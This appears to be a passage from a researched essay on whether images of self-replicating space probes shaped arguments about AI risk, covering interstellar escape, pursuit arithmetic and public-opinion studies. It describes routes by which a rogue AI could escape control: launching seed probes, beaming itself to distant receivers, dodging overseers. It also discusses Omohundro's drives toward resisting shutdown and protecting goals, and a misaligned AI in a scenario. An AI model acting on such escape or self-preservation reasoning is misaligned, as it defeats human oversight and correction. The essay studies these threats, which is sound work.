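A probe at another star would have to make its own chips and power supply, and nobody could reach it for decades. An AI's copying itself to a second computer therefore does not show that it could refine ore on an asteroid. The two kinds of escape are connected mainly because an AI might have to escape to other computers first, since its developers could otherwise switch it off before it built a spacecraft.

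### Escaping from Earth

One post on the LessWrong forum, *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, describes an AI escaping into space. The post assumes a world with several superintelligences. The friendly ones defend people but stay on Earth, perhaps because the police forces or armies that control them have no mandate to settle space. A hostile AI that escaped could use the resources in space to build a laser with a beam wider than the Earth, or steer a large rock at us. The defenders might have nothing big enough to stop such an attack.

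A commenter replied that large structures in space are fragile, so an AI on Earth could wreck the laser with a projectile that cost far less. The post's author tended to agree, but thought an AI farther out could still gather enough resources to win. That depends heavily on how far out it is. An AI in the asteroid belt is less than an hour away by radio, and existing rockets can reach the belt. It would be out of reach only if the defenders failed to follow it, which is the failure the post is meant to prevent.

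Other writers worry about interstellar departures in general, whether by people or machines. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that once people have settled many stars, any one settlement could release something that destroys all the rest. Stone lists self-replicating machines among these dangers. Stone is certain that they are possible and puts the chance that they could end a galactic civilisation at 75 per cent, but calls these figures guesses.

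Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) why settlers would be hard to govern after they left. If one group conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might take millions of years to find out and respond, and each would prefer to let another respond. Forethought therefore wants every probe that leaves the Solar System to carry a superintelligent overseer that can stop the colony from launching any probe without a copy of that overseer. The idea comes from a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a later scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040.

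*How to make the future better*, which also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses space more briefly. One reason it gives for having rules in space is that somebody could grab resources in the solar system that nobody owns yet. This worry is about who gets the resources, and an AI wouldn't have to escape from anyone to take them.

Putting these texts together gives an argument for irreversible escape:

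1. A rogue AI could build and launch a seed that grows into a factory at another star.
2. One success would be enough.
3. People could not catch the seed or recall it.
4. Its copies would keep the AI's goals.
5. The loss would therefore be permanent.

### Could a rogue AI build and launch a seed?

This premise goes back to Freitas's REPRO and the NASA team's lunar factory, which both start from a seed. Their designers expected to need a long engineering programme, but AI-risk writers often assume that a superintelligence would finish the engineering quickly.

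Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) questions that assumption. Epoch, which studies trends in AI, quotes Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a population of superhuman AIs would probably have near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very fast once it automated AI research, but points out that almost nobody has worked out how hard it would be for even such an AI to develop the spacecraft.

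Epoch suggests first defining the technology exactly, and uses self-replicating interstellar probes as its example. The next steps are to specify how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control, and then estimate how long they would need. Epoch knew of only one public study like this, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size in weeks. Nobody has published a similar estimate for a probe.

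Epoch answers the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence could do by starting with a weaker case. Suppose there were a billion AIs, each about as good as the best human experts. If they could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter AIs could too. If they probably couldn't, we would at least know that the argument depends on abilities beyond those of human experts.

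Closure is especially difficult for an AI trying to escape. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019), which discusses a paper co-written by the novelist Stephen Baxter, suggests partial replication, in which machines make what they can, import the rest, and become self-sufficient as their industry grows. That could work well on the Moon. But a rogue AI that still needs chips from Earth has not escaped, because people can stop sending them. It would have to stay on good terms with its suppliers until it could make everything itself.

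In *AI 2027*, people solve this problem for the AI by building its industry. If the AI's robots weigh 60 kilograms each, a million a month comes to 720,000 tons a year. If output doubles every year, the total passes REPRO's launch weight of 10.7 million tons in about four years. Producing that much weight is easier than building REPRO, though, because most of REPRO is fusion fuel, and robot factories make neither the fuel nor the engines that burn it.

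A launch might also be hard to hide. Accelerating REPRO's 443-ton seed to a tenth of the speed of light would take about 2 × 10²⁰ joules, roughly a third of the energy the world uses in a year, even with no losses and no fuel for slowing down. Accelerating Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator to the same speed would take less than four hours' output from a large power station. An AI could probably hide the smaller launch among ordinary industrial activity, but probably not the larger one. Whether inspectors could detect an escape in time therefore depends on how small a working seed can be, which nobody knows.

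Timing is also a problem for an escaping AI. While it is weak, it cannot acquire the mines, factories and rockets it needs without somebody noticing. Once it controls enough of them to launch a starship freely, it may be strong enough to take over Earth, as in *AI 2027*, and then has no need to flee. Escape makes most sense for an AI between these stages, with a large industry of its own and rivals it cannot beat. The LessWrong post describes roughly this situation, with friendly AIs guarding the Earth, but those AIs would also be watching for a launch.

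### What Musk has promised

An AI might not have to start such an industry in secret, because some people want to build one. *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft 'Von Neumann probe'* (The News International, 2026) reports that Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, claimed in February 2026 that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would become the first von Neumann machine. It also reports that when Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, asked in June whether SpaceX should build a von Neumann probe, Musk replied that "a legion of Optimi combined with solar panels" would be the first one.

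In this sentence, Musk states an aim but gives no design, weight, destination, date or means of travel. Humanoid robots could supply the labour and solar panels the electricity, at least near a star. The robots would still need mines, refineries, chip factories and machine tools, and somebody would have to show that they could build and run all of these without supplies from Earth. W. E. Bradley's imaginary machine shop, for example, had to import its computer chips.

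Nobody has demonstrated a machine that makes a complete working copy of itself from raw ore, let alone at another star. Spacecraft are also very slow relative to the distances between stars. Nicholson and Forgan gave their simulated probes roughly the speed of Voyager 1, less than a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed, a journey of ten light-years takes more than 100,000 years.

Estimates of when this might change vary widely. Ellery regards self-replication as a near-term technology and thinks it may arrive before interstellar propulsion, which he expects to be practical within half a century. In 2013, Nicholson and Forgan thought advances in 3D printing might lead to sufficiently complex self-replicating machines in the coming centuries. Stone quotes a median forecast of 2248 from the prediction site Metaculus for the first interstellar mission with people aboard. A probe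 could go much sooner because it needs no life support, and fast progress in AI could bring all of this about earlier than these estimates.

### Is one success enough?

The second premise resembles David Brin's principle that it takes only one civilisation to send out probes. Stone quotes the novelist Charlie Stross, who made the same point about hostile probes: "it only has to happen once".

A launched seed still has to survive the journey, find suitable materials and build at least one copy that can do the same. If an AI launches fifty seeds and defenders have a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one gets through. But if only one arrival in ten can build a working copy, the chance that at least one seed succeeds falls to 22 per cent. An AI could improve its odds by launching more seeds, but it might also be easier to notice.

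Stone argues that small chances add up in a settled galaxy. If each of 100 million star systems has a one-in-a-billion chance per century of releasing a deadly machine, the chance that at least one does within 5,000 years is over 99 per cent. This calculation treats the systems as independent. A commenter objected that people would almost certainly build a superintelligence before they settled other stars, and that it would have plenty of time to bring the whole civilisation under its control. The chances would then no longer be independent, because one government would be preventing releases everywhere. Stone thought the first interstellar mission might come before superintelligence, in which case the settlers could leave without any such government.

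Another reader of Stone's post thought that a galactic civilisation could defend itself against von Neumann probes. Stone cannot imagine a defence against a probe that studies its opponents and redesigns itself to beat them. But the defenders would have a whole star system's industry to use against a newly arrived probe, which would have only what it brought. One success would be enough only if the probe could first grow somewhere undefended, and for now every star except the Sun is undefended.

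### Could anyone catch it?

Recall would fail because an AI that meant to leave would ignore the order, but people might still be able to catch it. Hanson's racing colonists and Keith Wiley's fleeing probes were hard to catch because their pursuers could go no faster than they could. A probe from Earth might be slower than the craft people send after it.

Suppose a probe sets out for a star ten light-years away at 10 per cent of the speed of light. The journey takes 100 years. If people launch a pursuer ten years later, it has 90 years to cover the same distance, so it must average more than 11.1 per cent of the speed of light to arrive first. In general, for a distance *d* in light-years, a probe speed *v* as a fraction of the speed of light, and a lead of *L* years, the pursuer's average speed must exceed

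d / (d/v − L).

A ten-year lead is not much of an obstacle here. It becomes a serious one when the probe is fast:

| Probe's speed | Time to go ten light-years | Speed needed after a ten-year lead | Lead that makes pursuit impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 100 years | 11.1% of light speed | 90 years |
| 20% of light speed | 50 years | 25% of light speed | 40 years |
| 50% of light speed | 20 years | impossible | 10 years |
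| 99% of light speed | 10.1 years | impossible | 37 days |

Stone uses the same reasoning to suggest that a launch might not be the point of no return. A mission that left in the next few decades would be slow, and later craft with better engines could probably catch up. Stone is writing about human settlers, whom the later mission would invite to join a common system of government. A superintelligence could foresee the pursuit and wait until it could build a faster probe, but waiting would give people more time to discover its plan.

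A pursuer that only has to destroy the probe has a further advantage because it doesn't need to stop, and the need to brake made REPRO so heavy. A missile launched ten years late at 12 per cent of the speed of light would overtake the probe after flying for 50 years, six light-years from home. Hitting the probe would require very precise knowledge of its course, though, and a small change in that course might make the missile miss. If it missed, it could not search the destination, since at that speed it would cover the distance from the Earth to the Sun in little more than an hour.

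A pursuing ship may not need to arrive first. REPRO needs 1,000 years at its destination before its first copy leaves, so a ship that arrived centuries late could still find the whole operation on one moon. But if the seed doubled every year, as the NASA team hoped its lunar factory would, a ship arriving ten years late would find a factory about a thousand times the seed's original size. The ship might also have to search other moons for copies.

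In *War in space*, a talk for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin gives reasons to think defenders could stop intruders. He draws on AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of wars between galaxies. An invading ship has to slow down, and its exhaust makes it visible the whole time it is braking. A defender needs only a laser to damage a fragile ship or push a fast projectile slightly off course, and deflecting a projectile takes far less energy than launching it. Wiblin also thinks a network of sensors could let defenders find and destroy self-replicating probes before they multiplied.

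His defenders, however, occupy an entire galaxy and have perfected their technology. He stresses that humanity, by contrast, has nearly everything on one planet. People would need machines already at another star to intercept a rogue probe as it braked there. Putting machines at every star within reach would require sending out a great many probes of our own, as Sagan and Newman's galactic police would have had to do.

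Settling those stars would also give a rogue AI a faster way to escape. Tipler expected people to radio new instructions to machines at distant stars. If a probe had built a receiver and a large enough computer, a rogue AI on Earth could transmit a copy of itself there at the speed of light, and no spacecraft could overtake it. The AI would only need to copy its software, because the probe would already have done the mining and manufacturing. The receiving station could block unauthorised programs, but it would have to keep doing so against an opponent much cleverer than its designers.

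### Would the copies keep its goals?

The fourth premise comes from von Neumann's copier and from Freitas's and Tipler's confidence that engineers could keep the copies accurate. For an AI, it means the program that arrives will have the same goals as the one that left.

*Rogue ASI Can't Stay Aligned to Itself* disputes this. It argues that a superintelligence could not be sure that copies sent to other stars would stay loyal, so it might keep everything on one planet. The post offers this as a way to reconcile AI risk with the Fermi paradox, since AIs could destroy their makers everywhere and then stay at home. Sergey Popov's AIs also stay home, though for other reasons. A commenter on the post replied that the AI could send an exact copy of itself to command a fleet of less intelligent probes.

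An exact copy of an AI has the same goals as the original on the day it leaves. After decades of learning at an unfamiliar star, it might interpret them differently, and the original would not be there to correct it. Agent-4 faces a milder version of this problem in *AI 2027*. At first it doesn't know how to make its successor loyal, or even which of its own conflicting drives are its real goals. It has 300,000 copies working on these questions at about sixty times human speed, and it settles on giving the successor one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. All of this happens on computers that Agent-4 can inspect, whereas it could not inspect a copy ten light-years away.

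These doubts bear on whether a rogue AI would choose to leave, but they would not help people once it had left. If a copy's goals drift away from the original's, there is no particular reason for them to drift toward ours. The escape would be irreversible as long as the copies stayed outside human control, even if they disagreed with one another about everything else.

Forethought's proposal depends much more heavily on faithful copying. Its overseers must enforce the same rules at every star, without fail, for as long as anyone could launch a dangerous probe. Max Tegmark wanted simple guards that could not form their own plans, whereas Forethought's would be superintelligences strong enough to overpower everyone else in their star systems. If the overseers were identical, one bug could affect every colony, but using a different design for each would increase the chance that at least one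 was faulty. Forethought thinks error correction and mathematically verified software might make the scheme safe enough, and would probably oppose it without strong guarantees. A rogue AI would not put an overseer on its own probe, so requiring overseers would work only if somebody could stop unauthorised launches from the Solar System.

### What would people lose for good?

Wiblin extends Tipler's point about controlling a star system's resources to whole galaxies, and expects whoever settles a galaxy first to keep it, because a prepared defender is hard to dislodge. A rogue AI that reached an empty star would gain the defender's advantages once it had built up its industry, and any fleet sent from Earth to remove it would be exposed to its lasers while it braked.

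The same advantages would also protect people, if they had time to prepare. Wiblin argues that even an AI that wanted only paperclips would get more of them by using its own galaxy than by invading another. If defence is easier than attack, an escape is probably permanent, but people may survive it. Stone, however, thinks attackers will usually win once technology is advanced enough. In that case the escaped AI could come back and destroy us, but a stronger friendly AI could also drive it out of the stars it had taken. The bleakest version of the argument holds only if the AI is good at both attack and defence, which it might be if it grew much faster than we did.

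If it did not, people might lose only part of what they could have settled. An AI that reached one star would not immediately control the others, and if people expanded from the Sun at the same speed, the two might divide the Galaxy between them. Whether that counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how much of humanity's potential one thinks lies so far away. Someone who cares mainly about the people now alive would worry far more about the laser.

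In the second ending of *AI 2027*, the American company slows down and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee. That superintelligence makes a deal with China's weaker, misaligned AI, which gets resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. The Chinese AI leaves with permission, but if the deal turned out to be a mistake, people would have as much trouble getting it back as they would an AI that had escaped.

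## Did the image shape the arguments or only illustrate them?

Writers on AI risk plainly knew about self-replicating machines, but they might have reached the same conclusions without them. Four questions help to separate influence from illustration:

1. Does the writer cite earlier work on self-replicating machines?
2. Does the writer share its vocabulary?
3. Does the writer's argument take a premise from it?
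4. Would the argument still hold if nobody could ever build a self-replicating probe?

The best evidence that the image shaped an argument is a borrowed premise that the argument needs. Citations and shared wording are weaker evidence, because a citation shows only that the writer knew of a work, and words often spread without the ideas behind them. The fourth question can also mislead, since an argument that the image first suggested may now stand without it.

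| Writer | Citation | Vocabulary | Premise taken | If probes are impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saberhagen | no scientist, in his 1977 essay | gave others "berserker" | none known | first story unaffected |
| Tipler | von Neumann | "von Neumann probe" | a machine can copy itself | argument fails |
| Drexler | later designs follow NASA's | gave others "gray goo" | perhaps growth from one machine | gray goo unaffected |
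| Bostrom | Freitas, Drexler, Hanson | "von Neumann probe", "gray goo" | one launch can gain vast resources | takeover remains, stakes shrink |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Freitas, Hanson | no probe in their list of technologies | heat limits fast replicators | argument unaffected |

Only Tipler's argument needs the probe itself. Freitas and Merkle report that he inadvertently omitted earlier proposals for it from his references and corrected the omission 13 years later. It is harder to establish what Drexler borrowed. He knew the plans for manufacturing in space, but he could have got the idea of rapid doubling from bacteria, or from the crabgrass he used as a comparison. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the engineers but depend on them much less than Tipler depended on von Neumann.

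### What AI-risk writers borrowed

The best reason to suspect that the image shaped the arguments is that the same few people appear repeatedly in this history, most clearly Drexler, Freitas and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky and Soares were still referring readers to Freitas's gray goo paper in 2025.

The 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, popularised the idea that machines more intelligent than people would end ordinary human history. Vinge suggested that science-fiction writers may have been the first to feel the effect, because they were trying to write specific stories about the future and could no longer see past that point. He also wrote of "the runaway", meaning intelligence that keeps increasing. A single machine could keep becoming more intelligent without copying itself, so the word is weak evidence that he took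 the idea from self-replicating machines.

The borrowed calculations are better evidence that the image shaped the arguments. Without Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations, Bostrom could still have written in *Superintelligence* that the future might be very large, but he would have had less basis for estimating how many stars probes could reach.

AI-risk writers also adopted the idea that one launch is enough, which Tipler had applied to aliens and Bostrom applied to a superintelligence. The idea follows from replication alone, whatever the machine's goals or intelligence.

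In *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin trace current debates about AI much further back, as part of a conversation that has lasted for centuries. They find that pulp stories about machines that design their own offspring "strongly foreshadow" the interest in superintelligence. But two people can foresee the same problem independently, so showing influence would require evidence that someone read the stories and then used them in an argument about real machines.

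### Arguments that need no spacecraft

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), did that without a story about space. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he objected to the popular belief that a machine can do only what people have put into it, and must therefore stay under their control. He pointed to programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the people who had programmed them.

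He argued roughly that a learning machine can find strategies its makers did not foresee and act faster than they can follow. They may therefore understand what it is doing only after it has finished, even if they could have understood a slower machine in time. Being able to stop the machine does not help them if they do not yet know that they should. If they cannot interfere once it has started, they need to be sure in advance that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

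Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. By the time its owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the unsold bottles may have bankrupted him. In a more serious example, a machine learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country.

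In these examples, speed makes the machine hard to stop in time, as distance does for a probe. An order to stop REPRO has to cross several light-years, while Wiener's war machine acts before anyone has understood the situation. Wiener called its action "irrevocable", although the machine did not have to travel anywhere.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good made a different argument, which Vinge quotes and which does not require machines to multiply. Good's ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. The argument assumes that each improvement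 makes the next one possible, and does not establish how quickly the improvements would come.

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave the most systematic version at a conference in 2008. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, starts with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He argues that a sufficiently powerful AI with almost any goal would tend to do the following:

- It would improve itself, because a better system achieves more of its goal.
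- It would protect the goal from changes, since a future version that wanted something else would act against the present goal.
- It would resist being switched off, because a robot that is off wins no more games.
- It would gather resources, which help with nearly any goal.

Omohundro thinks the robot would also try to break into other computers and copy itself. Von Neumann does appear in this argument, but as a founder of expected utility theory. According to this theory, an agent that wants to avoid being exploited must act as if it were maximising some measure of how good outcomes are. His example of an exploitable agent is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles for ever, wasting time and fuel.

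However, the theory does not specify what the agent values. A robot that cared only about today's game would have little reason to resist being switched off tomorrow. Omohundro's conclusions hold best for systems that have lasting goals and can plan far ahead.

*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, comes close to the idea of the probe. An AI can protect itself by making copies, especially if they are far apart, because one accident is then less likely to destroy them all. Taken far enough, this would give the AI a reason to put a copy at another star, as Ivliev's AIs do. Someone who had never heard of Tipler or Saberhagen could arrive at the self-replicating probe by thinking about what an AI would want. In that case the probe is a consequence of the argument, and doubts about spacecraft don't weaken the rest of it.

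A later article in Scientific American builds on this line of thought, quoting Wiener's warning about purposes and applying it to a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to disable its off switch because it cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off. Others may have rediscovered Wiener's worries independently. One LessWrong contributor, in *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, was struck by how much of the paper overlapped with that site's discussions of AI risk.

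The probe therefore seems to have had little influence on why people expect an AI to go wrong, and much more on how much they think we could lose. Fiction in general is harder to rule out as a source of the expectation that AI will go wrong. Wiener cited Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind, and compared machines that follow instructions literally to the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and the wishes in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". The broom, which carries water until it nearly drowns the boy who enchanted it, is closer to a runaway replicator than anything Wiener wrote about machines.

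### Is AI risk just science fiction?

Some critics think the whole subject is a story presented as a forecast. WGBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015) called the singularity a fantasy that "pretends to be fact". Its evidence was that nobody had made a machine as intelligent as an amoeba, and that the intelligence shown by programs such as Siri and Deep Blue was really that of their makers. The argument was weak even in 2015, given what Wiener had written about checkers programs, and it looks weaker now that AI systems can win the International Mathematical Olympiad.

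*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) replies that critics often attack film plots, and have even attributed them to researchers who had distanced themselves from those plots. It grants that some science fiction has helped people understand how AI might behave, and prefers *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina* to *The Terminator*. But if fiction can improve the arguments, it can presumably also distort them.

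Yudkowsky had already warned about this in 2007, in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, says he first used the phrase in a 2003 talk. He mainly argues that a story cannot express uncertainty. A forecaster can give a 30 per cent chance to one outcome and 20 per cent to another, but a novelist has to choose one and supply all its details. People then discuss those details as a single possibility, and ask whether the future will be like *The Matrix* before anyone has given a reason to consider it.

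He puts this in terms of bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. He suggests that picking out a scenario as specific as *The Matrix* might take 100 bits. Someone who starts by asking whether it will happen has in effect skipped the first 98, which would have narrowed about 10³⁰ possibilities down to four. Most of the evidence is needed just to find the scenario, and a screenwriter has no reason to gather it.

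Yudkowsky admits that he too has treated fiction as evidence. When somebody cited a character from one of Vinge's novels to make a point about brain implants, he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about the abilities of a person who did not exist.

By this standard, a scenario that ends with probes leaving the Solar System calls for caution. If it has five steps, each 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has only about a 33 per cent chance of happening. Adding vivid details would make the scenario more memorable but could only make it less probable. The image in Yudkowsky's essay of a superintelligence "snapping nanotechnological fingers" deserves the same suspicion.

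The warning about fictional evidence applies more to some ideas borrowed from the engineers than to others. A calculation of how much energy a 30-gram craft needs is not fictional evidence, because anyone can check it. But nobody knows how to make a 30-gram craft that could rebuild an industry, so the assumption that one could is more like a detail in a story.

The warning did not persuade every critic. *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a post on a blog critical of futurists, quotes a reader who called futurists' dismissal of science fiction their "latest gambit". People whose forecasts sound like novels do benefit from declaring novels irrelevant. That is a reason to check their arguments for hidden details taken from stories, but it doesn't refute the arguments.

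*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, surveys 300 works of fiction and forecasting and groups the hopes and fears in them into four pairs. People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity, and hope to stop working but fear becoming redundant. They hope AI will fulfil their desires but fear they will no longer need one another, and hope for power over others but fear the machines will rise up. In each pair, whether the hope or the fear comes true depends on who has control.

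Berserkers fit the last pair quite well, as weapons that outlived their owners' control. Gray goo and the paperclip maker fit less well, because neither rises up against anyone. In *The automaton chronicles*, an article in *Nature*, Cave and Dihal (2018) trace the hopes back to the golden handmaidens that Hephaestus builds in the *Iliad*. They also describe a later fear that runaway technology might produce creatures that supersede humanity. That fear can take the form of a probe, but it is much older than spacecraft.

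### Do stories change what people think?

*Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode et al., 2024) points out that researchers have catalogued stories about AI but know relatively little about whether the stories change anyone's views. Many people have seen such stories. In a 2016 CBS News survey cited in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of several AI films. The same paper describes a British survey by Cave and colleagues in which most of eight common narratives about AI caused more concern than excitement. Neither survey shows whether the stories made people worried or whether people recognised fears they already had.

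Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested this more directly in an experiment they describe on Good Authority, a political science website. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which science-fiction films and series they had seen, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half of the sample got the questions about films first, to bring killer robots to mind. On average, neither this order nor calling the weapons "killer robots" made a significant difference. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more than others did, especially if they got the film questions first.

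The result for heavy viewers matters here because people who write about AI risk are probably heavy consumers of science fiction too, judging by Yudkowsky's argument about Vinge's character. But the experiment did not assign anyone to watch the films, so the same temperament might make people both enjoy science fiction and distrust autonomous weapons.

A story written to make a point can change how concerned readers are. In the experiment behind *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about a risk such as deepfakes or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some stories followed a single victim and others gave statistics. Every story raised concern, and those about one victim raised it slightly more, by an estimated 0.06 on the study's measure, which seemed to be because they were more vivid. The most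 compelling story, about an AI-designed nerve agent, was also the only one set in the future.

Stories can also make a remote danger feel closer. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write about their own lives in an imagined future with the help of an AI system. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and another, with 894, was about cyberattacks on satellites. Writing the story made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's short account of the same subject did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations respectively. At that size of effect, the average writer would feel closer to the risk than about 64 per cent of the readers. Feeling close to a risk is different from thinking it likely, though, and neither experiment was about dangerous AI.

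Arguments can also change people's minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where Soares spoke and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

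These people had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Their estimates were also unusually high from the start. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5 per cent. Still, the event suggests that newcomers can become more worried after hearing the case made at length without berserkers or probes.

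None of these experiments used a self-replicating probe, so they cannot show how much that image affects people. They do make it plausible that a vivid story adds something to an argument, though usually only a little.

### What the image may distort

The berserkers may have taught readers to expect hatred. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls that at first every article about the institute's work on AI risk had a Terminator in it, although real AI systems have no malevolence. Writers on AI risk reply that their arguments have never relied on malevolence. In 2010 the Singularity Institute dismissed robot rebellion as science fiction. Its explanation, headed "Indifference, Not Malice", was that people need scarce resources to live and an AI might use those resources for something else.

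This reply is convincing as a description of the arguments. It also fits some of the fiction, since Dick's automatic factories and Reynolds's greenfly aren't hostile to anyone. But people remember the Terminator, and thinking of a machine as an enemy leads them to ask who would win the war. If they pictured an indifferent machine instead, they would be more likely to ask what goal its makers gave it, which is a more useful question.

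A launch also happens on a particular date, so anyone who pictures an AI escaping in a spacecraft may assume that people stay in control until then, when they could have lost control gradually over the years before. Wiener described this slower process with the example of a clever Greek slave who ends up directing his less intelligent Roman owner. Taylor and Dorin find it in older fiction, including Butler's novel *Erewhon* and works by George Eliot and E. M. Forster, in which people grow weak because machines look after them so well.

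The usual reply is that gradual and sudden loss of control can belong to the same story, as they do in *AI 2027*, where people build the AI's factories and hand over their decisions long before any probe leaves. But a reader who remembers only the ending may watch for the wrong thing. A government that relied on an AI to run its power grid and hospitals might be unable to switch it off even though the AI had gone nowhere. Wiener thought people also have trouble controlling processes much slower than themselves, such as political history, because each person sees only a small part of them.

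Finally, the image may draw attention to distant galaxies and away from the harm AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, who lived in the United States and Britain according to the University of Zurich. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more.

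*From catastrophic to concrete*, by the European think tank CFG, gives a different reason to talk about nearer dangers. It argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that people worry more when they hear about threats such as losing their jobs. One obstacle it lists is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly repeated doubling adds up. If that is right, most people find it hard to grasp the exponential growth that makes a self-replicating probe alarming to engineers.

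Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against the claim that fear of one danger reduces fear of another. It does not show how legislators or researchers divide their time, which is limited in a way that worry is not.
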